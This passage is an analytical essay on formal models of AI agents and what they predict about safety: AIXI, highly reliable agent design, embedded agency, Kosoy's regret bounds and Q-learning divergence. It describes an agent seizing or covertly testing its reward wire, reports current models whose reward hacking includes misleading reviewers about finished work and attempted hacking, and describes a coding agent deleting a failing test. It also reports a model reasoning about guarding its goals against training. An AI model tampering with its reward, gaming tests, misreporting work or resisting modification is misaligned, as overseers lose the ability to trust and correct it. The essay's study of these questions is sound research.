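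Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original AIXI from exploratory engineering because nobody could ever build it. They rely instead on variants for environments that contain a finite amount of information. A computer could run these variants in principle, so their conclusions do not depend on infinite computing power.

### How a reward maximiser would come to seize its reward

Their main example is an agent that takes control of its own reward. Suppose a supervisor presses a button whenever a machine makes a diamond, and each press sends a reward down a wire. AIXI maximises nothing but its total reward, so diamonds matter only because they lead to rewards.

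The machine considers many hypotheses to predict its rewards. Some include the button and the wire, while others just connect reward to diamonds. As long as nobody touches the wire, both kinds predict the same rewards, so the evidence does not favour either. Their predictions differ about what would happen if the machine itself sent a signal down the wire.

Suppose first that the machine is sure the wire is what counts. It has $T$ cycles left, and rewards range from 0 to 1. Making diamonds earns an average of $w$ per cycle. Taking over the wire would use up $c$ cycles, during which the machine earns nothing, and would succeed with probability $p$. After that it would receive the maximum reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, but if it failed, the supervisor would switch it off. Seizing the wire has the higher expected reward when

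$$p\,(T-c) > w\,T$$

If $w$ is 0.6, $c$ is 100 and $p$ is 0.9, a machine with 1,000 cycles left has an expected value of 810 from seizing the wire and 600 from making diamonds. With 200 cycles left, the values are 90 and 120, so it goes on making diamonds. Seizing the wire has the higher expected value only when more than 300 cycles remain.

The machine may initially think the wire probably doesn't matter. Suppose the program connecting reward to diamonds is 10 bits long and the one connecting it to the wire is 14 bits long, so the wire gets a probability of 1/17. The machine could settle the question by sending one brief signal down the wire, and would lose at most one cycle's reward, or 0.6. If the wire does determine reward, the machine could gain about 210 over the next 1,000 cycles. The expected gain from the test is therefore about 210/17, or 12, which is far more than the possible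 loss, provided nobody notices the test and punishes the machine.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed this kind of behaviour mathematically in 2011 and, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard report, showed that several kinds of advanced agents would take direct control of their inputs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare these agents to rats in 1950s experiments that pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains, even instead of eating. Daniel Dewey showed that AIXI-like agents will in general find and modify whatever produces their rewards, so an agent that gets its rewards from people would try to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism.

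The most important assumption is that the agent chooses an action *because* it predicts that the action will bring reward. Wyeth notes that in standard reinforcement learning, an algorithm instead uses rewards to train a system, which later carries out whatever behaviour it has learned. A network trained with the diamond button might come to value diamonds or the supervisor's approval, or it might repeat movements that came before the button was pressed in training. AIXI has its goal by definition, so studying it cannot show which of these outcomes training would produce.

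The argument also assumes that the agent can reach the wire, has a high enough chance of success and has enough time left to benefit. If $p$ is smaller than $w$, seizing the wire is never worthwhile, however much time the agent has left. A supervisor who gave an average reward of 0.95 per cycle would therefore remove the incentive in this example, at least if the agent expected the rewards to continue.

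Stating the assumptions exactly lets researchers ask which changes would prevent the behaviour. Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent can avoid the problem if it knows something about its environment beforehand, if it maximises a utility function instead of a reward, and if that function refers to the agent's own model of the world. An agent whose utility function counts the diamonds in its model has no reason to tamper with a wire, because it predicts that tampering will not make any diamonds. However, someone would have to find the diamonds in that model, which is MIRI's ontology identification problem again. Dewey proposed agents that learn what people want, but their designers would still have to specify what counts as evidence about people's preferences.

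### Why a predicted failure is easier to trust

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a safety plan will fail, but much less comfortable using them to predict that one will work. A plan has to withstand everything a capable AI might do, so a single way around it is enough to defeat it. An engineer who has heard about the diamond machine can check whether her own system has anything like the wire and whether the system could reach it. She would learn something useful from this even if most of the model were wrong.

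If the theorist had found no way around the plan, she would have learned much less, because there might still be one that involves something the model left out, just as the model of the heated room left out the storm. Wyeth adds that a superintelligent agent would pursue its goal so hard that a goal that was almost right might not be good enough. To be confident of success, a theorist would have to know that the model still holds after vast increases in intelligence. This is one reason Wyeth likes AIXI, which already represents the limit of such increases, although it leaves out how a real system would reach that limit.

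Formal models can also predict failures that real systems would not have. AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head, for example, but a real robot could easily learn not to. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that the failures commonly attributed to AIXI when it is part of the world it models actually occur. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions along with the environment's responses. This work helps modellers know when to stop relying on AIXI.

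A false alarm usually does less harm than false reassurance, but if theorists reject every plan that some ideal agent could defeat, they leave engineers with nothing to build. In one case that is hard to settle, a commenter on Wyeth's post argued that an AI that knew its goals were imperfect could notice and correct the flaws, so a nearly aligned AI might become fully aligned. The commenter left open how nearly aligned it would have to be at the start, and whether it would finish before doing drastic harm. AIXI is little help with that question because its goal never changes.

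### Four arguments for a theory of agency

A theory of agency could have uses other than predicting how plans fail. Rice and Manheim distinguish four arguments for highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and decide. The arguments differ widely in how precise a theory they require. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support two or more further levels of abstraction, and imprecise if it can support at most one. Their example of a precise theory is an economics that could get from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.

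The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend because it assumes only that the research produces something useful for safety, which even an imprecise theory may do. Wei Dai, for instance, thought that decision theory could help people understand AI failures caused by flawed decision procedures. The argument does not compare research programmes, so finding a better one would not refute it. Evidence that the research did more to speed up dangerous AI than to make AI safe would count against it.

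Deconfusion requires two larger assumptions, that people cannot align advanced AI while they are still so confused about minds and agency, and that they can reduce this confusion by working on it directly. Its supporters compare trying to align AI without first reducing the confusion to building a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. The research can succeed without producing a precise theory, or any theory, if it makes people much less confused. Rohin Shah objects that an imprecise theory is too many steps removed from real systems to help align them. Richard Ngo points out that machine learning research also reduces confusion, as when language models helped clarify whether an AI could understand human values.

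The remaining two arguments need a precise theory. To separate them, Rice and Manheim let $P(x)$ mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how an advanced AI system $x$ will act. The argument from precise specification holds that a theory can make this true of at least one system, which people would build from the ground up. The argument from prediction holds that a theory can make it true of every system, including neural networks whose reasoning nobody can follow:

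$$\exists x\,P(x) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,P(x)$$

Precise specification would lose most of its appeal if good reasoning is inherently messy, as Christiano is said to expect, or if the theory took too many resources to use in any practical system, as Dewey thinks plausible. It would also be of little use if someone else built powerful AI first. But no single failed design could refute the argument for it, since the next design might work. The prediction argument is much easier to refute, because one capable system that the theory could not predict would be a counterexample. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this argument. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, does make it, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Without statistical mechanics, physicists could in principle calculate everything from quantum mechanics, but in practice they could predict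 little of interest.

Except for incidental utility, all these arguments come with the claim that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it. Using models alongside engineering doesn't require so strong a claim. Someone can accept that theory reduces confusion without believing that engineers can do nothing useful until it does. In Rice and Manheim's diagram of the logic, the case for HRAD depends on machine learning safety being unlikely to succeed. Anyone unsure about that has a reason to support both, and Rice and Manheim report that most people in the debate favour doing so.

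The inference about the diamond machine is much more modest than Wentworth's goal. It attributes one kind of behaviour to one class of agents:

$$\forall x\,\bigl(A(x)\rightarrow F(x)\bigr)$$

Here $A(x)$ means the agent meets all the assumptions, and $F(x)$ means it takes control of its reward. An agent that met the assumptions and left its reward alone would refute the claim. But finding out whether $A(x)$ is true of a trained network is very hard.

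### What trained models have shown

Reward hacking in current models looks like evidence for the inference. Redwood Research has described models whose write-ups convince reviewers that unfinished work is finished, and Christiano discusses a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face to earn a reward. Christiano's example is especially close to the diamond machine, because the model leaves its task and tries to get the reward another way.

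Reward hacking does not require an agent that plans to get reward. In one experiment, a circuit that could not plan picked up a nearby computer's radio signals, and the genetic algorithm kept it because it scored well. Training can reinforce a trick in a language model in the same way. Amodei and his colleagues did not need a theorem to foresee the problem in 2016, when they gave the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its camera. Ring and Orseau's earlier analysis identified assumptions from which the behaviour follows, but it did not show that trained networks would satisfy them.

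An experiment could help distinguish planning from habit. Researchers could put a model in an unfamiliar environment where it can edit the program that scores it, and vary the quantities in the inequality. A model that plans for reward should tamper more often when tampering is likely to succeed, when more of the task remains and when honest work earns little reward, even if nothing similar came up in training. A model that has merely learned some tricks should tamper mainly in situations resembling those where the tricks were rewarded, and the length of the remaining task should make little difference. The researchers would also need to ensure that the model did not recognise the test. Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed no such experiment, and in 2014 they would have had no suitable model to try it on.

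*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

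Arithmetic shows why an agent with a lasting goal might think this way. Suppose that sacrificing its goal in one training task raises the chance that later models will pursue that goal by 1 in 100,000 per task. If those models will handle a million tasks, the agent loses one success now and gains ten later, on average. The calculation is the same whether the goal is good or bad.

Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that a very capable system would by default have incentives to resist people who tried to modify it, and GLM-5.3's reasoning loosely fits that expectation. They did not say how capable a model would have to be, how often it would reason like this or what observation would prove them wrong. AIXI gives no reason to expect the behaviour, because nothing that happens to AIXI can alter its formula, so it has nothing to protect. GLM-5.3 may instead have picked up the idea from the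 many texts about AIs that guard their goals against training, much as Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's blackmail came partly from science fiction.

The formal work therefore warned early of both kinds of behaviour, but it made no prediction that these observations could have refuted. A testable forecast would also need a theory of which goals and habits a given kind of training produces. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for work on this because a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in another setting. The agenda aims to control learning through the factors that influence it.

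Some of that work also relies on idealisations. Singular learning theory, for example, is a rigorous mathematical account of how a learner that follows the rules of probability comes to favour some explanations of its data over others. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory holds only in a certain regime, and that the finite size and high dimensionality of real networks limit how far it applies to them. The essay describes the experiments inspired by the theory as useful interpretations of machine learning, but not as confirmation of the theory.

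## What formal models leave out of practical architectures

Most formal models of agents describe something simpler than any system people build. Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but, according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no standard model of an agent. The models theorists use mostly rely on some or all of five idealisations: the agent has unlimited computing power, a clean boundary separates it from the world, it maximises an explicit reward or utility function, people could in principle read its model of the world, and it acts as a single agent with one purpose.

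### What each idealisation excludes

No real machine has unlimited computing power, and limiting it changes more than an agent's speed. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme starts from AIXI and tries to repair its faults, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) lists. Putting time limits on AIXI's programs typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but that is still far too slow. Fast algorithms that provably approach the best behaviour exist for much smaller worlds, with a manageable number of possible states and no irreversible mistakes. Even fifty objects with ten possible states each have $10^{50}$ combined states. If some mistakes are irreversible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

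Practical systems use heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually work. A chess program, for example, counts the pieces to approximate a known ideal, the full search of the game tree. Heuristics for running an office may not approximate any ideal calculation, and in that case a theorem about ideal agents is little help in predicting where the heuristics will fail.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems, examines the clean boundary between agent and environment by contrasting two invented characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, sees it only through the screen, and can hold all of it in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also made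 of the same materials, so it can damage her and she can modify herself. Unlike AIXI, which resembles Alexei, every real system resembles Emmy. The difference matters most for language models with tools and memory, which can edit files that their own software reads, and for teams of agents, which spend much of their time predicting one another.

Developers train many networks with an explicit reward function, but the finished network need not contain it. Hand-built cognitive architectures, in which programmers design separate modules for memory, perception and planning, may have no reward function. Such a household robot might have rules for recharging, for answering the door and for choosing between the two, without any quantity that the whole robot maximises. Theorists who infer a utility function from behaviour can always find one that fits, because a function that gives a point for doing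 exactly what the system does will fit any system. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued along these lines that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees, and wants a theory that would identify which systems are agents and what their goals are.

People can usually read the memory module of a hand-built architecture. A trained network's knowledge is spread over its connections, and interpretability researchers can recover only parts of it. Dalrymple and his colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate world model that people can audit. AIXI's hypotheses are separate programs with known weights, but Kosoy points out that these programs predict the agent's own inputs. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are short. Equations for the colours falling on one person's retina would be extremely complicated, but AIXI weights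 its hypotheses by the length of that kind of description.

Treating a system as a single agent rules out teams, and it can also misdescribe a single program, which may contain a sub-agent with a different goal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and creates a sub-agent to raise money. The sub-agent cares only about money, so it may propose plans that look profitable and harmless but destroy the world. Such a sub-agent can also arise by accident, because if a search covers enough possible programs, the best-scoring one may itself be running a search with a different goal.

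Learning about other learners raises a further difficulty, known as the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, illustrate it with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other is using some strategy from a known class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. Suppose each player assumes that the other is repeating a fixed pattern of up to ten moves. A player who detects and exploits such patterns is not following one herself, so if both play this way, both assumptions are false. Convergence proofs for learners usually rely on the truth being among the hypotheses, which is a poor assumption wherever the world contains agents as complicated as the learner.

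### A coding agent written as a formal agent

A present-day coding agent consists of a trained language model and scaffolding that lets it read files, run commands and keep notes. Suppose a user asks it to repair a program that fails one of its tests. Let $c_t$ be the text the model can see at step $t$, including the request, the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands. The model assigns a probability to every possible output. The scaffolding draws one output $a_t$, carries out any command in it, and adds the result $o_t$ to the text:

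$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t\,a_t\,o_t$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the rule that turns text into probabilities. Anyone with the weights can compute this rule, unlike AIXI's, which is uncomputable. The rest of the description fits the network less well.

| Entry in the formal model | What the coding agent has | Can a modeller fill it in? |
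|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every output up to the length limit | Yes |
| Rule for choosing actions | $\pi_\theta$ and the method of drawing outputs | Yes, but nobody can read it |
| State of the agent | Weights, visible text, saved notes | Yes, with complete logs |
| State of the world | Files and running programs, plus anything on the internet it can reach | Only in a sealed test environment |
| Beliefs | No list of hypotheses with probabilities | No |
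| Goal | Several candidates that fit the same behaviour | No |
| Boundary | Several possible places to draw it | Only by choosing one |

If a modeller asks an agent for its beliefs, the answers may not guide its actions. The agent might reply that there is an 80% chance that the fault is in the date-handling code, then open a different file, because nothing in the design requires its next command to follow from its reply. In AIXI, by contrast, the weights on the hypotheses enter directly into the choice of action. The modeller could instead infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, as economists do with gamblers, but that requires knowing its goals.

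Suppose the developer rewarded the model during training whenever the tests passed. One candidate for its goal gives a point if the program works, and another gives a point if the tests pass. If the model could not alter the tests in training, the two candidates would have agreed on nearly every task. They disagree once the agent is free to delete the failing test:

$$U_{\text{works}}(\text{repair})=1,\quad U_{\text{works}}(\text{delete})=0, \qquad U_{\text{passes}}(\text{repair})=U_{\text{passes}}(\text{delete})=1$$

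If the agent deletes the test, that counts against the first candidate function but does not establish the second. The agent may have misunderstood the request, or copied programmers, who often delete outdated tests. It may also delete the test under one wording of the request and repair the program under another, in which case neither function describes its behavior.

The boundary between agent and environment is also hard to draw in practical systems. As Wyeth and Hutter describe the original AIXI, nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. A coding agent can violate that condition by adding a line to a text file of notes that the scaffolding loads at the start of every session, which changes its choices in later sessions. If the modeller counts the notes as part of the agent, then part of the agent is on a disk that other programs can write to, and if not, the environment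 can rewrite the agent's policy. If the agent starts four copies of itself to work on different files, the modeller also has to decide whether there are now five agents or one.

Some properties can still be proved despite these gaps. If the scaffolding blocks every command that would write outside one folder, no output of the model can damage files elsewhere. This holds for every possible $\pi_\theta$, so the proof requires no knowledge of the agent's beliefs or goal. But predicting what the agent would do with wider access depends on the entries that nobody can fill in.

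### How Q-learning loses its guarantee

Even a complete formal description may not cover the version of an algorithm that people run. Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms in reinforcement learning, is an example. In its table of states and actions, the entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. When an action brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the algorithm adjusts the entry:

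$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The discount $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now, and the step size $\alpha$ is how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the table provably converges to the true values.

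A table can't hold a value for every possible screen of a video game, so programmers use a formula or a neural network that calculates the values from a smaller set of shared parameters. Josiah Hanna, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows in his lecture slides how this can go wrong. His example, with slightly different numbers here, has two states with one action each. A single parameter $w$ determines their estimated values, which are $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second. The first state leads to the second and there are never any rewards, so both true values are 0.

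Let $w$ start at 10, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The estimates are 10 and 20. The algorithm discounts the second to 18 and moves the first a tenth of the way towards it, to 10.8. But changing $w$ also raises the second estimate, to 21.6, so the first now has to move towards 19.44. Every update at the first state multiplies $w$ by

$$1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1) = 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 1.08$$

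After 100 such updates, $w$ has grown from 10 to about 22,000, and it keeps growing as long as the updates continue.

With a table, the second entry would have stayed at 20 and the first would have settled at 18. Both would be wrong until the learner visited the second state, but the error could not grow without limit. Visiting the second state also helps when the estimates share $w$. If that state ends the task, its estimate moves towards 0. Because that estimate is $2w$, the update multiplies $w$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.6$. One update at each state then multiplies $w$ by $1.08 \times 0.6$, or about 0.65, so repeating the pair shrinks the error towards 0.

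The explosion therefore depends on where the data come from. A learner that learns from its own current behaviour cannot keep passing through the first state without reaching the second. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that this kind of learning converges when the estimates are linear in the parameters. The danger comes from combining shared parameters, estimates based on other estimates, and data from behaviour other than the policy being learned, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad. Estimates can diverge even when the algorithm updates all the states equally often, as in Leemon Baird's classic counterexample with seven states and two actions.

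DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, has all three parts of the deadly triad, so the proof of convergence does not cover it. Yet Hessel, Sonnerat and Modayil (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that it learned to play many Atari games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), researchers had for some time concentrated on linear methods because these had better guarantees, and DQN's success led them to investigate experimentally when the triad does harm.

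Theory was still useful. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) worked out when a simplified version of the deep update shrinks the largest error. Their analysis did not restore the original guarantee, but they used it to design an algorithm that learned simulated control tasks stably without the usual tricks, such as keeping a second, slower-changing copy of the network. The algorithm performed near or above the best existing methods.

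This history is less reassuring for safety than for games. Even if a theorem proves that the table version of an algorithm never takes some forbidden action, the network version may lack that property, and its scores may look fine until it reaches a situation where that action would earn more reward.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, published his own view of highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Open Philanthropy had commissioned the reviews of MIRI's papers. Dewey agreed with much of the case for HRAD. He found existing formalisms such as AIXI unsatisfying as accounts of how an AI should reason, and he thought some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. He also thought people should be very worried if they had no description of an advanced system that made them confident it was aligned, but he doubted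 that HRAD would produce one.

Dewey's main reason was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. HRAD aims at such a description, his term for a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, each chosen because it is desirable in itself. The closest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff's method of prediction, which did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind. He acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough.

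He had three further doubts about whether HRAD would apply. From his reading and conversations, he gathered that researchers who tried to describe modern machine learning this way had generally learned less than those who used other methods. An axiomatic design might also need too much computing power, and an approximation that was practical to run might lose the properties that made the original attractive, although he had no evidence on this. Lastly, HRAD's concepts might not match those needed to understand practical systems. For example, a network that learns to predict its inputs might in theory approximate Solomonoff's method, but that description might still be useless for understanding how the network works or fails.

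Dewey put rough numbers on his conclusions:

- About 25% that HRAD would be applicable to early advanced AI systems.
- About 20% that mature HRAD work would significantly help people build aligned systems around the time advanced AI became possible, supposing that they had done relatively little other alignment research. This figure also reflects how few AI researchers supported HRAD.
- About 10% that it would significantly help once he allowed for other alignment research, which might leave it little to add. He used this figure in deciding what to fund.

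He preferred to train systems to reason as people do, by imitating human demonstrations or following reasoning steps that people approve, and was about 75% confident that this alternative was more promising. A harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorsed. He also wanted systems to notice when a situation is unfamiliar or the stakes are high, and then act cautiously and consult a person. Because these methods resembled ordinary machine learning, he expected them to apply to early advanced AI, and he thought they would handle unanticipated problems better. He conceded that some parts of HRAD might be necessary for reliability, and that some failures would not appear in earlier systems.

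Even at 10%, Dewey was keen to fund some HRAD work, because few others would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. Developers have since built very capable systems that learn from human writing and ratings, so he was right that methods of this family would apply. But developers also reward answers that a computer can check, and this kind of training does not require anyone to approve the reasoning behind an answer. Dewey's argument for safety depended on that approval.

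Nate Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test. It combines ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and searching through a tree of possibilities, so it offers little to a researcher who already knows them. He thought a better precedent was probability theory, which researchers use to justify and assess learning methods without building complete ideal reasoners. This seems a fair answer to the complaint about AIXI's influence, but a theory that helps people judge their methods is much less ambitious than the complete description Dewey was assessing.

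Dewey and Kosoy differ most over how exact an understanding has to be. Kosoy argues that any aspect of agency nobody understands is a danger whether or not an AI has it. An AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs, and one that has it for unknown reasons is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. Dewey quotes Christiano's opposing view, in which the right behaviour is surrounded by "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors", such as asking the user what to do. A system that started anywhere in the crater would be corrected towards the centre. Christiano's view implies that many gaps in theory are tolerable, whereas Kosoy's implies that even one may be too many. Neither formal models nor tests of current systems have settled how large the target is.

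### When heuristics approximate something that fails

A technical adviser to the Open Philanthropy Project, reviewing a MIRI paper, expected real agents to reason with heuristics rather than prove theorems, and so doubted that logical paradoxes would affect them. Soares answered that if heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work very well either.

Demski and Garrabrant give an example of an ideal that doesn't work. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It is a short program with access to its own code and the code of its world. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, and takes the five if it can prove the five pays more. Otherwise it takes the ten.

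If the agent finds a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", it will take the five. The second half of the statement is then true because the agent does not take the ten, and "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the statement were provable, it would be true, and the agent can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. The agent will therefore find the proof if it searches for long enough and mistakenly take the five, and searching for longer cannot correct the mistake.

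No shopper reasons this way, and a network trained on people's choices would take the ten because it had learned that ten is more than five. Its heuristics do not approximate the proof-searching agent, so they need not have its fault. Soares's conditional is sound, but it applies only to systems that approximate the faulty ideal, and anyone applying it to a given system has to show that the system does.

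A related but more ordinary problem might affect trained systems. An agent that predicts its own behaviour may be certain that it will not take some action. The probability of any outcome given that action is then 0/0, which is undefined. A trained network would still produce a number rather than stop with an error, even though it has no data on that case. If the number were low, the agent would keep avoiding the action and never collect the evidence that could correct it. A coding agent might avoid a useful tool for years in this way. Engineers discovered this problem without Löb's theorem and know it as a problem of exploration. They usually treat it by making agents try unfamiliar actions, but this does not help when trying the action even once could be disastrous.

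### Proving what an unknown component must do

Kosoy handles the complexity of real systems by specifying what an algorithm must achieve and leaving open how it works. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, contrasts this with starting from a particular algorithm and trying to make it safe. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) includes her replies alongside his objections.

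The requirement usually takes the form of a limit on regret, the difference between what a learner earns and what it could have earned by knowing the truth from the start. If $V^*$ is the best achievable average reward per round, regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr]$$

If regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the learner loses at most 100 points in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 points in a million. The loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so the learner eventually does almost as well as if it had known the truth. Any algorithm that meets this limit is acceptable, including one that nobody understands. The limit becomes a safety guarantee if the designers choose a reward that an unsafe system could not earn.

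Most such proofs assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Kosoy wanted results for worlds with traps, which are states that ruin all later performance. In one of her designs, a person and an AI share controls, and the AI can either act or let the person act. She assumes that the person never enters a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action. The AI takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person might have taken, and it lets the person act less and less often.

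A later design does without the assumption that the person avoids every trap. It aims at what Kosoy calls the Hippocratic principle, that the AI should not make things worse than if the user had carried on alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. Byrnes gives an example in which a user has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action at random from its prediction of what she might do and chooses the one that it expects her to be happiest with later. If it misjudges a disastrous option as the best, the risk is at most the chance that at least one of the five is disastrous:

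$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

An AI free to choose any action might have picked the disaster with certainty. Here the AI can weigh the extra risk of about four percentage points against the likely benefit of choosing the best of five, and take control only if the benefit is worth the risk. The calculation leaves out how the AI makes its predictions, but it assumes that they are accurate or that their errors have a known limit, and that the user judges her own risks well.

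Byrnes finds this suspiciously easy. To predict the consequences of a user's research better than she can, the AI would have to come up with her ideas before she did. He thinks this takes a system that chooses what to think about, sets itself subgoals and learns which thoughts are useful. Such a system might work out that controlling its own off switch would help it think. If so, nobody could prove a limit on its regret without first dealing with that danger, and the proof would have to include it explicitly.

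Kosoy agreed that a capable system must learn in this active way, and said she was trying to formalise it. She answered the charge that the proof was too easy with an analogy from cryptography. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure if some mathematical assumption holds, and the proof covers every attack within the model, including ones nobody has imagined. She added that these proofs take hard work and still rest on assumptions that nobody can prove.

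Cryptographers state their assumption about a particular function, which anyone can then try to break. For a trained network, the corresponding assumption is that it meets the regret limit. Kosoy said that ordinary Q-learning certainly does, but that little can be proved about the deep version "because we understand deep learning so poorly". She believes that successful deep learning algorithms do satisfy some such limit, but that researchers have not yet found the right description of it. A commenter on *Modeling versus Implementation* suggested her approach as a way to prove things about systems nobody can inspect. Cole Wyeth was not persuaded, but said that more serious study might change his mind.

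Her approach does show that people can prove useful things about a system while treating the network inside it as unknown, and that the first proof about the coding agent, the one about the folder, was not a special case. So far, however, the proofs that need no assumptions about the network concern what the surrounding software permits, and the more ambitious proofs assume properties that nobody has established for a large network.

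### Removing the idealisations one at a time

Kosoy says she makes as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, provided that some of the core difficulty remains. She then solves the simplified problem and relaxes the assumptions. For example, her earliest design with shared controls required the user to be more likely to take the best action than any other. The next required only that the user sometimes take the best action and avoid traps, and the Hippocratic version requires even less.

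In their survey, Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four topics but warn that these are not separate problems. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which blurs the boundary between the agent and its environment. A solution that removes one idealisation but keeps the others may therefore stop working when the next one is removed.

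Work on limited computing has come as far as Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 result, which uses the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. A partial hypothesis about a string of bits might be that every odd-numbered bit is 0, which does not specify the even-numbered bits. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit that description. This helps with the grain of truth problem because a small agent's hypothesis can be true without being complete.

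The agent judges each action by the worst result that its hypothesis allows, and chooses the action whose worst result is best:

$$V_h = \max_x \,\min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward}]$$

Suppose one slot machine pays between 0.4 and 0.9 on average, another pays between 0.5 and 0.6, and an adversary may choose the averages within those ranges. The worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, so the standard is 0.5 per round. A learner that earns 0.5 per round from the second machine meets this standard, even if the first was paying 0.9 throughout. This guarantee is weaker than the usual one, but it still holds when the learner cannot fully describe its environment.

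Kosoy and Pathak found a learner for one family of these problems that runs in reasonable time and whose regret grows at about $\sqrt{T}$, which is close to the best possible. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard. The family is simple, with linear constraints and rewards and rules that stay the same in every round, whatever the learner did before. Writing software is different because each edit changes what the next one will do. Earlier in 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* described running code for agents that plan by the same worst-case rule, also in a small finite setting. This is progress from an ideal that no computer can run, but it has reached only very small problems. The effort has also been small. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an application for money to hire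 a third researcher, lists a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the past year.

Work on the boundary between agent and environment has described the problem better than it has solved it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring were already studying agents inside their environments in 2011. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports their finding that an agent whose choices nobody can predict may earn more reward than a deterministic one. An agent outside its environment, like AIXI, never gains by choosing at random, so whether an agent is inside its environment affects even basic advice about how to act. Theorists later used reflective oracles to define a class of agents that can reason about one another without an infinite regress. But Kosoy notes that there are many such oracles and the agents must all use the same one, as if someone had designed them together.

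The most direct repair is a self-predicting variant of AIXI, but Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about which actions it would take, and resorted to worst-case assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes another design for settings with several agents. The agent is part of the universe it models, and it chooses by what it expects to happen given each action. This describes an embedded agent precisely, but these expectations are undefined for any action the agent is certain it won't take, as in the problem of the two bills.

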